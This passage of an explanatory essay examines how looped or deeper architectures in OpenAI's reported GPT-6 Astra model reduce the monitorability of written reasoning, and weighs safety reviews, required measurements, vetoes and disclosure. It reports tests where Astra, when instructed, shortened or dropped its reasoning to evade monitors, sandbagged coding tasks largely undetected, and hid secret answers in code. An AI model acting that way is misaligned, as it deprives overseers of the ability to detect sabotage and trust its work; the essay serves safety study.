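Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, wrote that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Hashim reports that others object to even a small step in this direction because they want a norm that developers never trade monitorability for performance.

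Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons don't depend on architecture.

The earlier example of a rule applied many times in a row shows the effect of doubling a model's depth. To apply the rule 10,000 times, a 60-layer model has to write down at least 166 intermediate results, and a 120-layer model at least 83. The deeper model can do longer stretches of work without writing anything down, but most of a long computation still has to pass through the text. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from being a model that reasons entirely in unreadable vectors. But OpenAI hasn't published the depth of Astra or GPT-4, so outsiders can't check the ratio.

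Raschka notes that OpenAI has not officially confirmed that Astra uses loops, though he thinks it highly likely. The factor of two could also mean twice as many ordinary layers. That would make little difference for monitoring, because an ordinary model with 120 layers can go as long without writing as a looped one with 120 layer passes. A rule that banned loops but allowed any number of layers would therefore not limit how long a model can go without writing.

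### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitorability fell substantially compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows some of the results, including two from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tested Astra before release. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
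|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on maths problems without written reasoning (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Obeyed an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Sandbagged answers that a monitor caught from the reasoning, after an instruction to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

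When Astra was not told to hide anything, most of the fall occurred because it tended to write shorter reasoning that left out information the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the change in controllability, the model's ability to shape its reasoning on request. That statement doesn't cover what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which is the ability loops should affect most directly. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rise together.

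The looped model Inkling 2 Mini gives a rough estimate of how much architecture could matter. Its time horizon without written reasoning was 2.3 times as long with three passes as with one. Astra's horizon is 8.6 times Sol's. If loops had helped Astra as much as they helped Inkling, other causes would still have to account for a factor of almost four. The two horizons come from different tests, and UK AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training. Still, the comparison fits Pachocki's view that most of the decline has other causes, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from architecture.

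In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) names three of those causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between supervised and unsupervised text. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them smarter even when they write nothing. Comparing matched models with and without recurrent depth would separate these causes from the effect of architecture, but OpenAI appears not to have published such a comparison.

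### Who reviewed the choice

OpenAI appears not to have said publicly who reviewed Astra's architecture, whether a safety team could have stopped it, or which measurements determined how much recurrence to allow. The reported limit on recurrence suggests that someone weighed monitorability against performance. Pachocki knew the argument for doing so, since he co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that set it out.

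The safety checks that OpenAI does describe come later in development. Since the Hugging Face incident, a new model has had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it widely. This can keep a misaligned model out of wide use, but by then the company has already paid for the training run. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes The Information's account and says it did not intend Astra to write out its reasoning less often. If so, the company learned of an important safety property of its model by measuring it afterwards.

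### Whether the effects are real and hard to undo

People who want safety teams involved in architecture decisions have to defend four premises: that architecture affects safety, that the effects are hard to undo after training, that they don't show up in the loss, and that an early review takes little effort. All four hold for only some parts of a model.

Matched experiments support the first premise in a few cases. Batch normalization made image classifiers easier to attack, and additional loops made two small language models harder to monitor on some tasks. Studies of the small parts of a language model usually don't test safety itself. For instance, gated attention nearly eliminates massive activations, but nobody has published a test of whether matched gated and ungated models differ in their refusals. A safety team that objected to a normalization layer in a language model would therefore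 have little evidence to show the engineers.

A safety team with power over architecture could also make the wrong choice. In 2022, it might well have required SoLU, an activation function that seemed to make neurons far more readable with almost no loss in performance. The company might then have trained several generations of models with SoLU before SoLU's designers decided that their readability scores were a poor guide for choosing architectures.

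Whether the second premise holds depends on the part of the architecture. Raschka describes how the developers of the looped model Nanbeige4.2-3B got better results by training it from scratch than by converting a finished ordinary model, which suggests that the decision to use loops, at least, should be made early. Other parts are fairly easy to remove. For instance, fine-tuning was enough to remove LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL. And if a model has learned to work with different numbers of loops, as the research version of Inkling 2 Mini has, the developer can run fewer loops without retraining it, though the model loses some ability. That loss matters more after release, when customers depend on what the loops made possible.

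Developers could also leave the architecture alone and build better tools for finished models. OpenAI is working on monitors that read a model's activations and on training models to confess misbehaviour. Its tests of Astra show how well monitoring can work without legible reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra wrote much less reasoning than usual, and none in some successful attacks. A monitor that also had access to its actions caught every attack.

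Sandbagging was much harder to catch, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. When Astra was told to fail coding tasks without being detected, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor flagged only 2.1% of the sabotaged answers, although it could see the full record. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not be able to catch covert sandbagging reliably. Tools of this kind therefore work well against conspicuous misbehaviour, but poorly when only the intention distinguishes sabotage from an honest mistake.

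Another of OpenAI's tests shows how the limit on depth still makes secret reasoning easier to detect. The company asked Astra to secretly solve a maths problem that takes the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, while working on a programming task, and to hide the answer in its code. Astra found the answers, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed the extra maths, because the model had to write in order to think and couldn't disguise what it wrote. A much deeper architecture could solve more such problems without writing, which would directly weaken this protection.

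Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks this protection deserves less care, arguing that legible reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that a tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it before a replacement exists. Shavit's argument is stronger where architecture is concerned, because OpenAI's own results on sandbagging show that no replacement is ready.

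### What loss reveals and what a review costs

The third premise is the best supported. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, sandwich normalization shrank the largest activation to about a seventh of its size while perplexity barely changed. Going from four to eight loops left the accuracy of the looped Ouro models about the same but reduced their monitorability on some tasks. A team that looked only at loss and benchmark scores would have missed both changes.

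A safety review adds little when a change that might help safety also lowers loss, because developers will find and keep the change anyway. For example, developers adopted gated attention for its effects on loss and training stability, and it also removed most massive activations without any safety team asking for it.

Capability and safety conflict in choices about depth. Looping layers lowers loss for a given number of weights, but it also lets the model do more without writing out its reasoning. Even without loops, models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable when they write nothing. A developer who selects designs by loss alone is therefore likely to select for less written reasoning without intending to. This is a much stronger reason for a safety check than the general observation that loss doesn't measure everything.

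As for the fourth premise, a review costs little if it uses experiments that the developer runs anyway. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens. If the number of tokens grows in step with the weights, compute grows with the square of the model's size:

$$\frac{C_{\text{small}}}{C_{\text{full}}} = \left(\frac{N_{\text{small}}}{N_{\text{full}}}\right)^2$$

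where $N$ is the number of active weights. Beam has 23.4 billion. A matched pair of models with 0.5 billion each would then cost about 0.1% of the full run, and a pair with 6 billion about 13%. Beam's developers trained models across this range to test their changes, so a safety team could have borrowed them and paid only for the testing.

The cheapest models are the least informative. A model with half a billion weights can show whether massive activations form, but it can show little about how a frontier model would hide a plan, because it doesn't reason well enough to form a plan of any consequence. A useful comparison of monitorability needs models that can solve multi-step problems in writing, and these cost more.

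Acting on a bad result can also cost far more than the review. One outside developer estimated that a looped model with 10 trillion weights would perform like an ordinary one with 13.8 trillion, so giving up loops would mean building a model 38% larger for the same performance. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka describes a smaller saving. Running 22 blocks twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different blocks once, and the cache of keys and values is just as large, so the saving is in the memory that holds the weights. The larger figures may come from comparing models of equal quality rather than equal depth, and they are weak evidence of what OpenAI saved.

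Competition makes it harder to justify giving up loops. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are already discussing similar techniques. The basic idea dates from 2018, and anyone can download several looped models. A company that refuses to use loops may lose customers without making anyone else's models easier to monitor. Loops also offer a commercial advantage because, as Kahn notes, rivals find it harder to copy a model by training on its reasoning if part of that reasoning never appears as text.

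Pachocki expects that progress in AI will increasingly depend on how much confidence developers have in their monitoring. If a company can't safely use a model that it can't monitor, monitorability is worth money to it, whatever its competitors do. This incentive would slow a race between companies but probably not prevent one, because a company gets the extra performance at once and may not suffer from the loss of oversight until something goes wrong.

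### Advice and required measurements

The mildest arrangement is for a safety team to give advice. In a talk titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recommended that the field develop measures of monitorability and that developers use them when deciding what to train and deploy. He saw no significant downside to either. According to 凤凰网's summary, researchers made the more specific recommendation that before adopting an architecture that doesn't support monitorable reasoning, a developer should consider whether to go ahead, and should record its decision. Keeping such a record takes almost no effort, and in Astra's case it would have shown who made the choice and on what evidence.

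Advice has little influence when a lot of performance is at stake. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has qualified its preference for monitorable models with the words "all else equal", but competing designs are seldom equal in other respects. A company could make the phrase precise by treating designs as equal if their compute efficiency differs by less than 5%, since Beam's developers could not distinguish smaller differences from noise. It would then choose the design that is easier to monitor, read or steer. Many choices of normalization and activation function would fall within that margin. Recurrent depth would not if its benefits are anywhere near the estimates, so this rule would have had no effect on Astra.

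A company could go further and require certain measurements before it scales a design up. Which measurements make sense depends on the part:

| Architecture choice | What to measure before scaling up |
|---|---|
| Normalization and gates | Refusals after quantizing the activations, and steering with pushes that turn the activations by the same angle |
| Activation function | Resistance to jailbreaks, including attacks that don't use gradients |
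| More layers or more loops | Ability without written reasoning, and monitorability, in models of equal perplexity |
| Unreadable reasoning steps or memory | Whether the model can learn to carry out a hidden task without any sign of it in the text |

For the first two rows, the models must also have had the same safety training, or there are no refusals to compare. These tests would mainly show whether the parts matter at all. If a few rounds showed no difference, a company could justifiably stop running the tests.

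For the last two rows, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to tell a worrying design from ordinary progress. A developer would measure ability with and without written reasoning on a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Suppose that in past models each additional point of overall ability came with $s$ points of ability without writing. If a new design adds $\Delta E$ points overall and $\Delta N$ without writing, the excess is

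$$\Delta N - s\,\Delta E$$

For example, if $s = 0.8$, a design that adds 5 points overall and 10 points without writing has an excess of 6, because the trend predicts a gain of 4 points without writing.

This test would detect an architecture that shifts reasoning out of the text faster than usual, but not the trend itself. If Pachocki is right about the causes, each generation could pass the test and still be harder to monitor than the last. A company would therefore also need a fixed minimum for monitorability that applies whatever the cause of the decline.

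Redwood Research also outlines stress tests in which a model works on a main task and a forbidden side task, while a monitor tries to catch it. The testers start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, then train the model to hide the side task. The training matters because a model could otherwise do badly on purpose. Doing enough runs to get a clear answer need not be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the monitor's success rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 380 runs per model in which the model misbehaves.

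### A power to stop

A veto would give a safety team the most influence, but it would also do the most damage if the team were wrong. The evidence on normalization, gates and activation functions comes nowhere near justifying one. The SoLU episode and the image research, where the ranking of activation functions changed with the length of training, are both reasons for caution.

The case for a veto is stronger for designs that remove the limit on hidden reasoning, such as a model that feeds its own vectors back in for thousands of steps, or a group of agents that exchange activations instead of text. Doubling a model's depth still leaves monitors plenty to read, but thousands of unreadable steps may leave them nothing, and a company that had built its products on such a model would find it hard to go back. A sensible veto would require those who want to build such a model to show first, in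 smaller models, that some other kind of monitoring works just as well.

OpenAI has nearly accepted a rule like this. In Astra's system card, it promises that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The company has not said where the limit lies or who decides that a model has reached it, so the promise does not bind anyone in particular.

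OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted one large run on August 28, after new safety and security requirements were in place. The pause followed a public embarrassment and concerned the security of the training environment, not the model's design. But it shows that a leading company can interrupt its most important work for safety reasons and still release a frontier model within weeks.

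Depth between these extremes is the hard case. A company might reasonably let its engineers double a model's depth after measuring the effect, and require a safety team's approval for any larger increase. The exact multiple would be somewhat arbitrary, but the limit would be meant to prevent a series of small increases that each look harmless next to the one before. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 helps guard against this because it measures from a fixed point.

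### Disclosure and outside audits

A safety team inside a company can't do much about competitors, but public disclosure might help, because part of the danger comes from what companies believe about each other. Pachocki said he replied to the report on Astra to keep confused reporting from setting off a race towards unmonitorable models, but he had to do it in a social media post, with a number nobody could check.

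Redwood Research wants companies to report such numbers regularly and have outsiders verify them. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Redwood includes prototypes because an architecture is easier to abandon early in research. To avoid revealing a model's design, a company could report its opaque serial depth as a multiple of an open model's, calculated by the same published method. The company would also publish a policy on which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would show that one of them is safe, and roughly how much of its research effort goes into them.

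The reports would need to describe how agents communicate and what they store, as well as depth. Redwood Research acknowledges that agents could share parts of their caches of keys and values, and so communicate in a form nobody can read, with only a small increase in depth. Prefix Sliding, which Kahn mentions, raises the simpler question of whether the developer keeps records. The model keeps the original prompt and its most recent reasoning but discards much of the text in between, which a monitor can still read if the developer saves a copy.

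Disclosure gives away some intellectual property, as Redwood Research admits, and Achiam has argued that publishing technical methods speeds up the spread of dangerous capabilities. Both concerns are weaker for a single ratio than for a full description. They hardly apply to the small parts of a model. Developers of open models already publish their activation functions and normalization layers, but there are no reports of how these affect safety.

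Outside auditors could check claims that a company won't document in public, and they might not need to see the architecture to do it. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if those employees also had a way to report false statements to the auditor. Auditors could influence a design if they talked to the engineers during development, but they could only describe a finished model.

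So far, outsiders have mostly received finished models, and only for short periods. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read its reasoning on two of those days. UK AISI did not finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent. Neither organization could say whether a different architecture would have been safer.

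Pachocki proposes safety standards that companies must meet before they continue development, enforced by independent auditors, governments or international bodies. According to Mills, he has also said OpenAI is discussing concrete standards with outside organizations. A common standard would answer the objection about competitors better than any internal team could, because every company would give up the same performance.

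Such a standard could require a company to record who approved a large increase in hidden depth and which measurements that person had seen. If the standard covered only finished models, auditors would learn about the next Astra's architecture when it was too late to change it.
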